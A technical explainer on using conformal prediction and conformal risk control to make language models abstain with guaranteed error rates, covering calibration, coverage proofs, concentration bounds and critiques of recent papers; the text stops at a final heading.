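# Conformal prediction for abstention: coverage guarantees in language, multimodal and agentic AI systems

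## Calibration sets, exchangeability and the basic coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that bounds the error in a predictive model's output. The user runs a trained model on past cases with known answers, records how badly the model did on each, and turns that record into a rule for new cases. The rule produces a set of candidate answers instead of one, and the set contains the right answer with a probability the user fixes in advance, such as 90%. An AI system can use this set to decide when to abstain and say "I don't know" instead of guessing.

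Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) traces it to Vovk's student years in Moscow under Andrey Kolmogorov, who was then studying what makes a finite sequence random. The option to abstain is older. In 1970 C. K. Chow showed that a pattern-recognition system makes the fewest errors for a given rejection rate if it rejects every input whose most probable class has a probability below some threshold. Chow's result requires the true class probabilities, which a language model does not supply, whereas conformal prediction gives a coverage guarantee without them.

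### A model that may say "I don't know"

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, applied the method to LLaMA-13B, an early-2023 language model that is small and weak by 2026 standards. They used MMLU, a collection of four-option, exam-style questions in 57 subjects. For each question, they took the raw numbers the model assigned to A, B, C and D as its next word, converted them into four probabilities adding up to 1, and averaged these over ten versions of the prompt. The letter with the highest average probability is the model's answer. That probability is a *confidence score*, a number attached to the system's own answer, where higher means more confident.

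A system can abstain by replying "I don't know" whenever its confidence score falls below a threshold λ. Choosing λ is hard because the scores may not be accurate probabilities. If they were, answers scored 0.9 would be right nine times in ten, and the user could set λ to the accuracy they wanted. LLaMA-13B's probabilities were roughly accurate on average, with a mean gap between confidence and accuracy that ranged from 1% in high school biology to 7% in marketing. But at particular confidence levels the model was clearly over- or underconfident in most subjects, and no theorem limits such gaps.

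The user therefore has to check the scores against a *calibration set* of n labelled cases, and choose the threshold from it. These cases must not be used in training, because a model tends to do better on examples it has trained on. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that a threshold chosen on training examples would probably be too strict, and the resulting prediction sets would miss the right answer too often.

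### Exchangeability

The calibration cases are informative about a new case only if it is of the same kind. More precisely, the cases must be *exchangeable*, which means that the sequence (Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁), consisting of the n calibration cases followed by the new case, has the same joint distribution as every reordering of it.

Shuffled exam questions are exchangeable. Suppose we shuffle 100 anatomy questions, use the first 99 for calibration and treat the last as the new case. Every question is equally likely to be last. The draws are not independent, because a question in the calibration set cannot appear again, and if the first 99 include most of the hard questions, the last one is probably easy. Exchangeability allows this dependence, so it is a weaker condition than the usual assumption of independent draws from one distribution. Kumar and colleagues did much the same with 16 MMLU subjects.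 They randomly split each subject's questions into calibration and test halves 100 times, aiming for 90% coverage, and in every subject the prediction sets contained the right answer about 90% of the time.

Ordering the questions from easy to hard breaks exchangeability, because the last question is then predictably harder than the ones before it. A change of subject also breaks it. In the same study, prediction sets calibrated on high school computer science and tested on business ethics contained the right answer only about 83% of the time.

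### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, requires retraining the model for every candidate answer to every new question, which is impractical for a large language model. In 2002, Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced *split* conformal prediction, which uses the trained model unchanged and needs only its scores on a separate calibration set.

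Each of these scores is a *nonconformity score* s(x, y), which measures how badly a candidate answer y fits an input x according to the model; higher is worse. Kumar and colleagues used 1 minus the model's probability for the option. Every candidate has a nonconformity score, even a correct answer that the model ranked last, whereas a confidence score applies only to the model's preferred answer. The user picks an acceptable error rate α, called the target level, and then proceeds as follows.

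1. For each of the n calibration questions, compute the nonconformity score of the *right* answer.
2. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the k-th smallest as the cut-off q, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new question, score every candidate and keep those at or below q. The candidates that remain are the *prediction set*.

With n = 99 and α = 0.10, k is 100 × 0.90 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.82, an option stays in the set when the model gives it a probability of at least 0.18. If the model puts 0.85 on B and spreads the rest evenly, the prediction set is {B}. If it puts 0.45 on C, 0.40 on D, 0.10 on A and 0.05 on B, the set is {C, D}.

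The guarantee fails without the "+1" in the formula. With 100 calibration cases and α = 0.10, the smallest cut-off that leaves at most 10% of the calibration scores above it is the 90th smallest score. By the argument below, the resulting set contains the right answer with probability 90/101, or 89.1%, just short of the 90% target. The formula gives the 91st smallest score, which raises the probability to 90.1%. With very few cases, k can exceed the number of calibration scores. For n = 8 and α = 0.10, k is 9, so the cut-off is infinite and the set contains every candidate. Ruling out any candidate requires at least nine cases at α = 0.10 and at least 99 at α = 0.01.

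### Why the guarantee holds

*Coverage* is the probability that the prediction set contains the right answer. For split conformal prediction with exchangeable data,

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof works by counting ranks. The 99 calibration scores and the score of the right answer to the new question make 100 scores. The user can't compute the new score without knowing the right answer, but it has a definite value. All 100 scores come from the same fixed function, so if the cases are exchangeable, the scores are too. If no two scores are equal, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest.

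The prediction set contains the right answer exactly when that answer's score is at or below the cut-off, which is the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. If the answer's score is among the 90 smallest of all 100, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so the cut-off is above it and the set includes the answer. Otherwise, at least 90 calibration scores, including the cut-off, lie below it, and the set excludes the answer. The answer's score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, and 90 of them put the answer in the set, so the coverage is 90%.

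In general, the coverage is k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, and rounding adds less than 1, the coverage is at least 1−α and at most 1−α + 1/(n+1). With 99 calibration cases, the method can overshoot its target by at most one percentage point. The upper bound matters because a set containing every candidate would trivially satisfy the lower bound.

Ties don't affect the lower bound, because a tie at the cut-off can only let more candidates in. They do loosen the upper bound, to which Angelopoulos and colleagues add the probability that the new score equals some calibration score. In the extreme case where every option of every question scores 0.5, the cut-off is 0.5, every option is included, and coverage is 100%. A language model that gives its confidence in round figures, such as 80% or 90%, will produce many ties. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest adding a tiny amount of random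 noise to the scores to break them.

### "Distribution-free" and "finite-sample"

The guarantee is *distribution-free*, meaning that the proof makes no assumption about the shape of the data, such as a bell curve or smoothness, and needs no correct statistical model. Cresswell (2025), in *Conformal Prediction*, stresses that the guarantee also does not depend on how the predictive model works or how its developers trained it. The proof does still assume exchangeability, which is a demanding assumption for a deployed system. The guarantee is also *finite-sample*, meaning that the bound holds at any n, whereas many statistical guarantees hold only in the limit as n grows.

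The guarantee holds at any n, but only on average over possible calibration sets and new questions. A user draws one calibration set and uses its cut-off, so coverage may stay somewhat above or below 90% for as long as that cut-off is in use. Vovk showed that, for independent draws without ties, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k. For α = 0.10, the distribution gives the following values.

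| Calibration cases (n) | Cut-off | Average coverage | Standard deviation between calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none (keep everything) | 100% | 0 |
| 9 | largest score | 90.0% | 9 points |
| 50 | 46th smallest | 90.2% | 4 points |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 90.0% | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | 90.0% | 1 point |

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%. In the MMLU experiments, some subjects had only about 50 calibration questions, so single trials could easily miss the target coverage even though the average over 100 trials matched it.

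The coverage guarantee does not require a good nonconformity score. Suppose the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, unrelated to the questions. The 90th smallest of 99 calibration scores will be close to 0.9, so each option, including the right answer, has about a 90% chance of staying in the set. Coverage is 90%, as it should be, but the average set contains 3.6 of the 4 options and is no help. A poor score makes the sets larger without raising the miss rate above α, and a better model or score shrinks them. Kumar and colleagues saw the same pattern across subjects, with the largest sets in formal logic and college chemistry, where LLaMA-13B was weak, and smaller sets in marketing, where it did well.

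The user has to choose the score before looking at the calibration results. If someone tries two models on the calibration set, keeps the one with fewer errors and then calibrates it on the same cases, the guarantee no longer holds. Because the model was chosen for doing well on those cases, its calibration scores are slightly too favorable, and a new case is no longer exchangeable with them.

### Answering only when one candidate is left

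As Cresswell notes, an automated system generally needs a single output. The simplest way to get one from a prediction set is the *single-candidate rule*, under which the system answers if the set contains exactly one candidate and otherwise abstains. In the worked example, the system answers B to the question with the set {B} and says "I don't know" to the question with the set {C, D}. It also abstains when the set is empty, which can happen with a low cut-off. If q were 0.30, an option would need a probability of at least 0.70 to be included, so the set for the question with 0.45 on C and 0.40 on D would be empty.

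There are alternatives to abstaining on a set like {C, D}. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) describes a procedure that rewrites the question with only the options in the set and asks the model again. For high-stakes uses such as disease screening, Kumar and colleagues argue that highly uncertain predictions should go to manual review instead of to the user.

The single-candidate rule can behave differently from a plain threshold on the confidence score. With the cut-off at 0.82, the system answers a question on which it gives B a probability of 0.47 and each of the other options slightly less than 0.18, because only B survives. It abstains on a question with 0.80 on B and 0.19 on C, because both survive. It therefore answers the question it is less confident about and abstains on the other. This cannot happen when the cut-off q is below 0.5, because two options cannot both have more than half the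 probability. The set then contains at most one candidate, and the system answers exactly when its confidence is at least 1 − q. Some later methods skip the set and apply a threshold to confidence directly. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for free text, where nobody can list and score every candidate.

"Coverage" has two meanings in work on abstention. In conformal prediction, it is the probability that the prediction set contains the right answer. In the older work on classifiers with a reject option, it usually means the share of inputs that the system answers. A system could have 90% coverage in the first sense and 20% in the second. A clearer name for the share of inputs answered is the *answer rate*, which Xu and colleagues call participation. Its complement is the *abstention rate*.

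The 90% coverage guarantee applies to all questions taken together, including those on which the system abstained, but users rely only on the answers it gave. Kumar and colleagues found that single-candidate sets were right close to 90% of the time in most subjects, but the rank argument does not ensure this, because the misses could be concentrated in those sets. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, argue that a system that returns either one answer or none should control the error rate among the answers it returns. It remains an open question how high that rate can go under the single-candidate rule when coverage is exactly as promised.

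## Which error the guarantee bounds

Under the single-candidate rule, a system whose prediction sets have 90% coverage can still get a quarter of its answers wrong. For example, 90% coverage allows 100 of 1,000 prediction sets to miss the right answer. If 400 of the sets contain exactly one candidate, the system answers those 400 questions. If all 100 misses are among them, 100 of the 400 answers are wrong.

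That 25% is the *error among answers*, the probability that an answer is wrong given that the system chose to answer. The *joint error* is the probability that the system answers and is wrong, counted over all questions, including those it declined, and here it is 10%. Another error rate is the probability that the system answers given that its answer would be wrong. This rate depends on the *base risk* μ, the error rate if the system answered everything. If μ is 30%, the model's preferred answer is wrong on 300 of the 1,000 questions, and the system answers 100 of those, so the rate is one third.

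| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 900 sets with the right answer / 1,000 questions | 90% |
| Joint error | 100 wrong answers given / 1,000 questions | 10% |
| Error among answers | 100 wrong answers given / 400 answers | 25% |
| Chance of answering when wrong | 100 wrong answers given / 300 wrong preferred answers | 33% |

Every wrong answer under the single-candidate rule is also a miss, so coverage of at least 1 − α keeps joint error at or below α. Error among answers can be much higher, because

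error among answers = joint error ÷ answer rate.

A joint error of 10% allows 40% of the answers to be wrong if the system answers 25% of questions, and all of them to be wrong if it answers only 10%. Joint error is a reasonable target for an operator who wants to limit total mistakes across a stream of questions. But a person reading an answer already knows that the system chose to answer, so Xu and colleagues consider the error rate among answers more useful.

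*FactTest*, presented by Nie, Hou and colleagues at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025, bounds the error in the last row of the table. It treats each question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model's answer is wrong, and the system answers only when the evidence against that hypothesis is strong enough. Applying the rank argument to wrong answers alone gives a simple bound of this kind. With 99 wrong calibration answers, the user sets λ just above the tenth-highest of their confidence scores. A new wrong answer is equally likely to take any of 100 ranks, and the system gives it only if it ranks in the top ten, which happens with probability 10%.

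That calculation leaves out right answers, so the bound does not limit the share of given answers that are wrong. Suppose a model is wrong on 900 of 1,000 hard questions. A 10% bound allows 90 of those wrong answers through. If the system also gives 60 of its 100 right answers, then 90 of the 150 answers it gives, or 60%, are wrong. Nie and colleagues report a measured accuracy gain of more than 40% from abstaining on question-answering benchmarks, but the bound does not guarantee that gain.

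### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control can bound joint error directly. The paper *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends split conformal prediction from missed answers to other losses. A loss is a number that measures how bad an outcome is, and here it must have a known maximum and never rise as the threshold gets stricter. The method picks a threshold that keeps the expected loss on a new case at or below α.

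Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied this to abstention. Their loss is 1 when the system answers wrongly and 0 when it answers correctly or abstains, so the expected loss is the joint error. Raising λ can only turn answers into abstentions, which means the loss on any one case can drop from 1 to 0 but never go back up. If W(λ) is the number of calibration questions the system would answer wrongly at threshold λ, the rule is to take the smallest λ for which

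(W(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With n = 199 and α = 0.10, W(λ) + 1 can be at most 20, so the rule allows up to 19 wrong answers. The user ranks the wrong calibration answers from most to least confident and sets λ just above the score of the 20th. If the model made fewer than 20 mistakes, the system can answer every question.

The proof again starts with a hypothetical user who can see the new case. Let λ′ be the smallest threshold at which the system gives at most 20 wrong answers on all 200 cases. This threshold doesn't depend on the order of the cases, so the new case is equally likely to be any of the 200, and the probability that the system answers it wrongly at λ′ is at most 20/200, or 10%. A real user can't compute λ′, but the actual threshold is at least as strict, because it allows at most 19 wrong answers in the calibration set and the new case can add only one more. Since a stricter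 threshold never raises the loss, the joint error at the actual threshold is also at most 10%.

The "+1" makes the rule only slightly more conservative. For independent cases without tied scores, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss is at most 2/(n+1) below α when the maximum loss is 1. The joint error in the example is therefore between 9% and 10%, provided the model makes enough mistakes for the limit to matter. The rule is also less conservative than the single-candidate rule, which counts misses on questions the system declined toward the allowed 10%.

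Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the rule on Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023. They scored confidence by how many of ten further responses agreed with the first. The joint error stayed within the bound on two question-answering datasets. With their baseline, a simpler rule without the "+1", the error could exceed the target when the calibration set was small.

### On average, or for this calibration set

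Like the coverage guarantee, this one holds only on average over calibration sets. In the example, if cases are independent and there are no ties, the true joint error follows a Beta(20, 180) distribution across calibration sets, with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. Nearly half of calibration sets produce a threshold whose true joint error is above 10%.

A developer who wants more assurance can use a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, where δ is a failure rate such as 10%. With δ = 0.10, an exact binomial calculation for the same 199 cases allows 14 wrong answers instead of 19, so the system must abstain more often. The average guarantee implies very little about individual calibration sets. For α = δ = 0.10, Markov's inequality shows only that the joint error reaches 100% for at most a tenth of them.

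### Why error among answers is harder to bound

Error among answers is a ratio, and both its parts shrink as λ rises. It can therefore go up when the system becomes more cautious, as in this invented case:

| Threshold λ | Answers | Wrong answers | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 1 | 5% |

Most of this model's mistakes have confidence scores between 0.8 and 0.9, so raising λ from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 58 right answers and only two wrong ones. The last step of the proof above then fails, because a stricter threshold may have a higher loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss for which the unmodified rule gives an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. The problem also affects Geifman and El-Yaniv's influential 2017 method for selective classification, which finds its threshold by binary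 search. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that such a search may not find a threshold that meets the target if the error can both rise and fall as the threshold increases.

One repair is to replace the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee for any bounded loss, but it is useless for error among answers. Suppose each wrong answer has a loss of 1 − α, each right answer −α and each abstention 0. The expected loss is at most 0 exactly when error among answers is at most α, because the negative losses from right answers offset the positive losses from wrong ones. But a strict enough threshold would make the system abstain on any given question, so the worst loss for a right answer is 0, which offsets nothing. Wrong answers still have a loss of 1 − α, and the correction for the unseen case adds more, so no threshold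 meets the target and the system abstains on everything.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with a milder one that takes the worst value of the average loss instead of the worst value of each case's loss. The milder repair preserves the credit, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large n. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) drops the condition that the loss never rises and instead uses a condition on the algorithm's stability, meaning how much its result changes when one case is left out. The original guarantee follows as the special case of perfect stability.

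### Learn then test

A more common approach is to test thresholds one by one. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a general procedure that works even when the error rate rises and falls as the threshold changes, and applies it to selective classification. For abstention, the user lists candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration results. The null hypothesis for each threshold is that the error rate among answers exceeds α. The user adds a margin for chance to the observed error rate to get an upper confidence bound, and the threshold passes if this bound is at most α. Any one threshold whose true error rate exceeds α passes with probability at most δ.

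If each test has a 10% chance of passing a bad threshold, the chance that at least one bad threshold passes could be far higher when many are tested. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022), which applies the procedure to lists of recommended items, uses 99 thresholds from 0.99 down to 0.01. The *Bonferroni correction* divides δ, here 10%, by the number of tests, so each of the 99 would run at about 0.1%. This is always valid, but it makes every test much harder to pass.

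*Fixed-sequence testing* tests each threshold at the full δ instead of dividing δ among them. The user starts at the strictest threshold, moves down in an order fixed in advance, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can pass a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. The error doesn't have to move steadily in one direction along the sequence. The user can then choose any threshold that passed, usually the one that lets the system answer the most questions. These tests assume that the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution, not just exchangeable.

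### Hoeffding, Bernstein and betting bounds

The margin for chance depends on m, the number of calibration questions the system would answer at the threshold. Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest margin:

√(ln(2/δ) / (2m)).

For m = 200 and δ = 0.1, this margin is 8.7 percentage points. To pass at α = 0.10, the observed error must be at most 1.3%, which allows at most two wrong answers in 200. The 2 inside the logarithm makes the bound two-sided, so it covers both underestimates and overestimates. A one-sided bound is enough here and has a margin of 7.6 points. With a Bonferroni correction for 99 thresholds, the two-sided margin grows to 13.8 points, and even 200 answers with no errors would fail.

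Hoeffding's margin is the same whether the observed error is 1% or 50%, although rates near 50% vary much more by chance. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed variance v of the losses:

√(2v·ln(2/δ) / m) + 7·ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1)).

With 200 answers, this margin is 5.9 points at an observed error of 2% and 11.0 points at 25%. At 25% it is wider than Hoeffding's, because the second term adds 3.5 points regardless of the variance.

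A betting bound tests a threshold with an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 unit of wealth and bets that each answered calibration question was answered correctly. Each bet multiplies the wealth by 1 + κ(α − r), where κ is the size of the bet and r is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With κ = 0.5 and α = 0.10, a right answer raises the wealth by 5% and a wrong one cuts it by 45%. If the true error rate among answers is α or higher, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and the chance of the wealth ever reaching 10 is at most 1 in 10. The threshold passes at δ = 0.1 if the wealth reaches 10.

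The table compares these bounds at α = δ = 0.10 for a single threshold. The betting row uses a constant κ of 0.5. The last row is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses exact binomial probabilities and applies only when each answer is either right or wrong.

| Bound | Most wrong answers allowed in 200 | Fewest answers that can pass with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, two-sided | 2 | 150 |
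| Empirical Bernstein | 6 | 71 |
| Betting, constant bet | 11 | 48 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 14 | 22 |

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared the Hoeffding, Bernstein and betting bounds on six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks included question answering, classification and extracting names from text. Despite the title, the method uses fixed-sequence testing to bound the error rate among answers. Kotte's version of the betting bound adjusts the bet as it processes the data. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target error rate, with targets from 5% to 20%, Hoeffding yielded a passing threshold for 51, Bernstein for 72 and betting for 80. In the main run, the error rate on the test data did not exceed the target for any of these thresholds.

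Most combinations failed under every bound. Kotte attributes this mainly to a base risk that was often far above the target, which forces any method to abstain on a minimum share of questions. The scan's starting point may also have contributed. The scan could begin at a threshold with as few as 20 answers, where none of the three bounds can pass at α = 0.10 even if every answer is correct, and it stopped at the first failure. This would hurt the Hoeffding bound most.

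The order changed at looser targets. At α = 0.30, the Hoeffding bound passed 42 of 179 combinations, the betting bound 41 and the Bernstein bound 35. Error rates near 30% have a high variance, so using the measured variance tightens the Bernstein bound only a little, and the bound's second term still loosens it.

### A 2026 bound without a margin for chance

In April 2026, Xu and colleagues proposed a way to bound the error among answers without a series of tests. The user fixes the answer rate, and the method computes a lower bound on accuracy among the answers. With n = 99 and a target answer rate of 50%, the system answers when its uncertainty is at or below the 50th smallest value in the calibration set. This part is sound, because by the rank argument the system answers half of new questions.

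The accuracy bound starts from Bayes' rule:

P(right | answers) = P(answers | right) × P(right) ÷ P(answers).

If c of the n calibration answers are right, the proof sets P(right) equal to c/n "by exchangeability". This step is wrong because P(right) is a fixed number, 1 − μ, while c/n varies between calibration sets, and exchangeability makes the two equal only on average. The bound on P(answers | right) has a similar flaw because the method chooses its level using the calibration data, but the conformal guarantee applies to a level chosen beforehand.

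A simple case shows the consequence. Suppose a model is right half the time and its uncertainty score is pure noise, so its true accuracy among answers is 50%. In one calibration set of 99 cases, 55 answers might be right, including 30 of the 50 that the system would give. The formula yields

(30/56) × (55/99) ÷ 0.51 = 58%,

which is supposed to be a lower bound on an accuracy of 50%. The formula exceeds the true accuracy in about 44% of calibration sets drawn from this example. The result is close to the plain 60% accuracy observed on the 50 answers because the formula shrinks that figure slightly and includes no margin for chance.

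The finite-sample claim therefore fails for the number a user would compute from one calibration set. Averaged over calibration sets, however, the formula does not exceed the true accuracy as long as answers at the cut-off are no more accurate than the answers the system gives, which should be true of any useful score. One valid repair is to choose the cut-off on half of the calibration data and apply a Clopper–Pearson bound to the answers in the other half. If 30 of 50 answers are right, the 90% lower limit is about 50%.

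Xu and colleagues found that accuracy exceeded their bound at every cut-off they tried with Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model. Their main experiments used 1,000 random splits of the data, but an average over splits would not show whether the bound failed on many of them. The paper also introduces a confidence score that does not depend on the faulty proof. The score measures how strongly the layers thought to store facts change the model's internal representation of the text. Across six datasets, the system's accuracy on the questions it answered averaged 75%, the highest of the methods compared.

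### A 2026 method with confidence bounds

In a method published in July 2026, Dong and Shinnou compute the error rate among the answers given at each threshold and add a one-sided Hoeffding or Clopper–Pearson margin to get an upper bound. They keep the loosest threshold whose bound is at most α, and if none passes, they report that the target is unattainable. Their theorem requires a list of K thresholds fixed in advance and tests each at level δ/K, a Bonferroni correction. The theorem is correct for independent cases, but the paper assumes only exchangeability, while the proof uses independence.

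The theorem does not cover the published algorithm, which tests every uncertainty score in the calibration set at the full δ and keeps the last one that passes, even if earlier ones failed. Dong and Shinnou justify this as fixed-sequence testing, but that method has to stop at the first failure. Adding the stop would not be enough, because the first test would cover a single answer, and even if that answer were right, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the error rate would be 90% at δ = 0.1. A valid scan would have to start at a preset threshold with enough answers to pass.

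The experiments used seven open-weight models released between 2023 and 2024, with 100 random splits of each dataset into calibration and test halves. The table shows results for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, with the Clopper–Pearson bound and a target of 10%.

| Model | Base risk | Error among answers | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 9.2% | 86.5% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 18.2% | 9.2% | 83.9% |
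| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 9.2% | 76.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 9.0% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% |

The choice of bound mattered most at strict targets. At a 5% target, Qwen2.5-14B answered 66% of questions with the Clopper–Pearson bound, which yielded a threshold on every split. With the Hoeffding bound, it answered 45%, and 19 of the 100 splits yielded no threshold. For Vicuna-13B, the Hoeffding bound yielded no threshold on any split, even at a 10% target.

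These averages don't directly test the guarantee, which limits the share of calibration sets that produce a threshold with error above the target. For Qwen2.5-14B at the 10% target, the error averaged 9.2% across splits, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one split in eight was above the target, though noise from the finite test sets would explain some of these cases.

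At the 5% target, calibration found a threshold for Vicuna-13B on only 14 of the 100 CommonsenseQA splits, and the error among answers on those 14 averaged 5.5%. For Vicuna-7B, it found one on a single split of TriviaQA, an open-ended trivia dataset, with an error of 5.7%. A valid guarantee would still allow these errors above 5%, because it counts every calibration set that yields no threshold as a success. When very few calibration sets yield a threshold, those few may have done so mostly by luck, so a threshold found at such a strict target is worth checking on fresh labelled data before use.

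## How often a system must abstain, and who answers instead

At a 10% risk target, Vicuna-13B answered only 13% of the CommonsenseQA questions in Dong and Shinnou's experiments. Some of the abstention was unavoidable, because the model gets 34.7% of those questions wrong and a threshold can withhold wrong answers but not correct them. The model's error rate and the target therefore set a minimum abstention rate that no confidence score, bound or calibration set can lower.

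### The minimum abstention rate

Let p be the answer rate. The model's wrong answers divide into those the system gives and those it withholds. If error among answers is at most α, the wrong answers it gives make up at most αp of all cases. The wrong answers it withholds make up at most 1 − p, which happens when everything it withholds is wrong. The two add up to the base risk, so

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), and therefore 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

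Even with a perfect score, Vicuna-13B would have had to abstain on at least 27% of the questions, so it could have answered at most 73%. The drop from 73% to 13% has other causes.

A joint-error target allows wrong answers on up to a fraction α of all cases, however few the system answers. The first inequality becomes μ ≤ α + (1 − p), and the minimum abstention rate falls to μ − α. If μ ≤ α, the system can answer everything under either target.

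In Kotte's example, a 72-billion-parameter model that extracts names from news text has a base risk of μ = 0.24. To keep error among its answers at α = 0.10, it must abstain on at least 15.6% of cases (0.14/0.90). In a set of 1,000 questions with 240 wrong answers, the best possible system gives all 760 right answers and 84 wrong ones, and withholds the other 156. Under a joint-error target, which counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, it can give 100 wrong answers and withhold only 140, but then 11.6% of its answers are wrong. A 3-billion-parameter model with a base risk of 0.42 must abstain on at least 35.6% of cases to keep error among its answers at 10%.

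Name extraction earns partial credit, so a single case can have a loss between 0 and 1. The minimum abstention rate still holds, but a system can reach it only if enough cases have a loss of 1. If every case had a loss of 0.24, dropping some would not lower the average, and a system with a target below 0.24 would have to abstain on everything.

### Scores that rank errors badly

In practice, a confidence score ranks some wrong answers above right ones, so a system that withholds low-scoring answers to reduce error also withholds some right ones. AUROC, the usual measure of this ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance. The table shows how often a system must abstain to cut the error rate among the answers it gives from 24% to 10%, assuming that the scores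 of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Abstention needed |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 23% |
| 0.8 | 42% |
| 0.7 | 73% |
| 0.6 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 100% |

If the score is unrelated to correctness, 24% of the answers above any threshold are wrong, so the system must abstain on every question to meet the target. A joint-error target is again easier to meet, because the system could answer a random 41% of questions and keep joint error just under 10%.

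Kotte compared six scores on eight datasets. Self-consistency, which measures how well ten sampled responses agree, ranked errors best on seven of them. On the eighth, which involved extracting structured data as JSON, the best score was the model's margin between its top choices for each word or word piece. The base risks below are averages over five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Base risk | Minimum abstention at a 10% target | Best AUROC |
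|---|---|---|---|
| JSON extraction | 3% | 0% | 0.82 |
| MMLU, humanities | 33% | 26% | 0.67 |
| CoNLL-2003 (names) | 36% | 28% | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA | 44% | 38% | 0.82 |
| WNUT-17 (names) | 48% | 42% | 0.65 |
| MMLU, science and maths | 52% | 46% | 0.60 |
| Few-NERD (names) | 54% | 49% | 0.72 |
| NQ Open (questions) | 80% | 78% | 0.81 |

These figures largely explain why most of Kotte's 716 combinations failed under every bound. Under the betting bound, 72 of the 88 combinations whose loss varied little from case to case passed, compared with 8 of the other 628. JSON extraction passed without any abstention, while nothing passed on NQ Open even at a 20% target. Merging several scores into one raised AUROC by only 0.004 on average and produced no passing threshold where every individual score had failed.

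AUROC averages over the whole ranking, but meeting a strict error target depends on the highest-ranked answers. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) examined semantic entropy, which is computed by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how spread out the groups are. Qwen3-4B often gave the same wrong answer in every sample, so many of its errors on TriviaQA had zero entropy, as did its most confident correct answers. Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions have zero entropy and 60 of those 400 answers are wrong. The strictest threshold then leaves an error rate of 15%, so a scan that starts there with a 10% target fails at the first step.

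Phillips and colleagues combined entropy with a correctness probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal representation of the question to predict whether its answer will be right. Averaged over four small models, the combination ranked errors better than entropy alone on all three datasets tested. It usually also brought the error rate among the answers given closer to the target, but not reliably on the hardest dataset when the probe was combined with semantic entropy. The probe needs labelled training cases separate from the calibration set.

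Much stronger systems also rank their answers poorly. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, had 16 agent systems audit 750 clinical cases and state their confidence in each verdict. The systems ran on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and the AUROC of their stated confidence ranged from 0.56 to 0.71. The AUROC had almost no correlation with accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, which left very few thresholds to choose from.

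### Too few calibration cases

The margin for chance also raises the minimum share of answers a system must withhold. Suppose the score is perfect, the base risk is 24% and α = δ = 0.10. The Clopper–Pearson bound allows 14 wrong answers in 200, so with 245 calibration cases the system withholds 45, or 18% instead of the 16% needed without the margin. With 29 cases, 22 of them right, it must withhold all seven wrong answers, or 24%. With fewer than 22 right answers, no threshold passes and the system never answers. In Kotte's experiments, cutting the calibration share to 10% of the data reduced the betting bound's pass rate from 11.2% to 4.2%, and Hoeffding's from 7.1% to 1.1%.

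### Is a guarantee worth having if the system mostly refuses?

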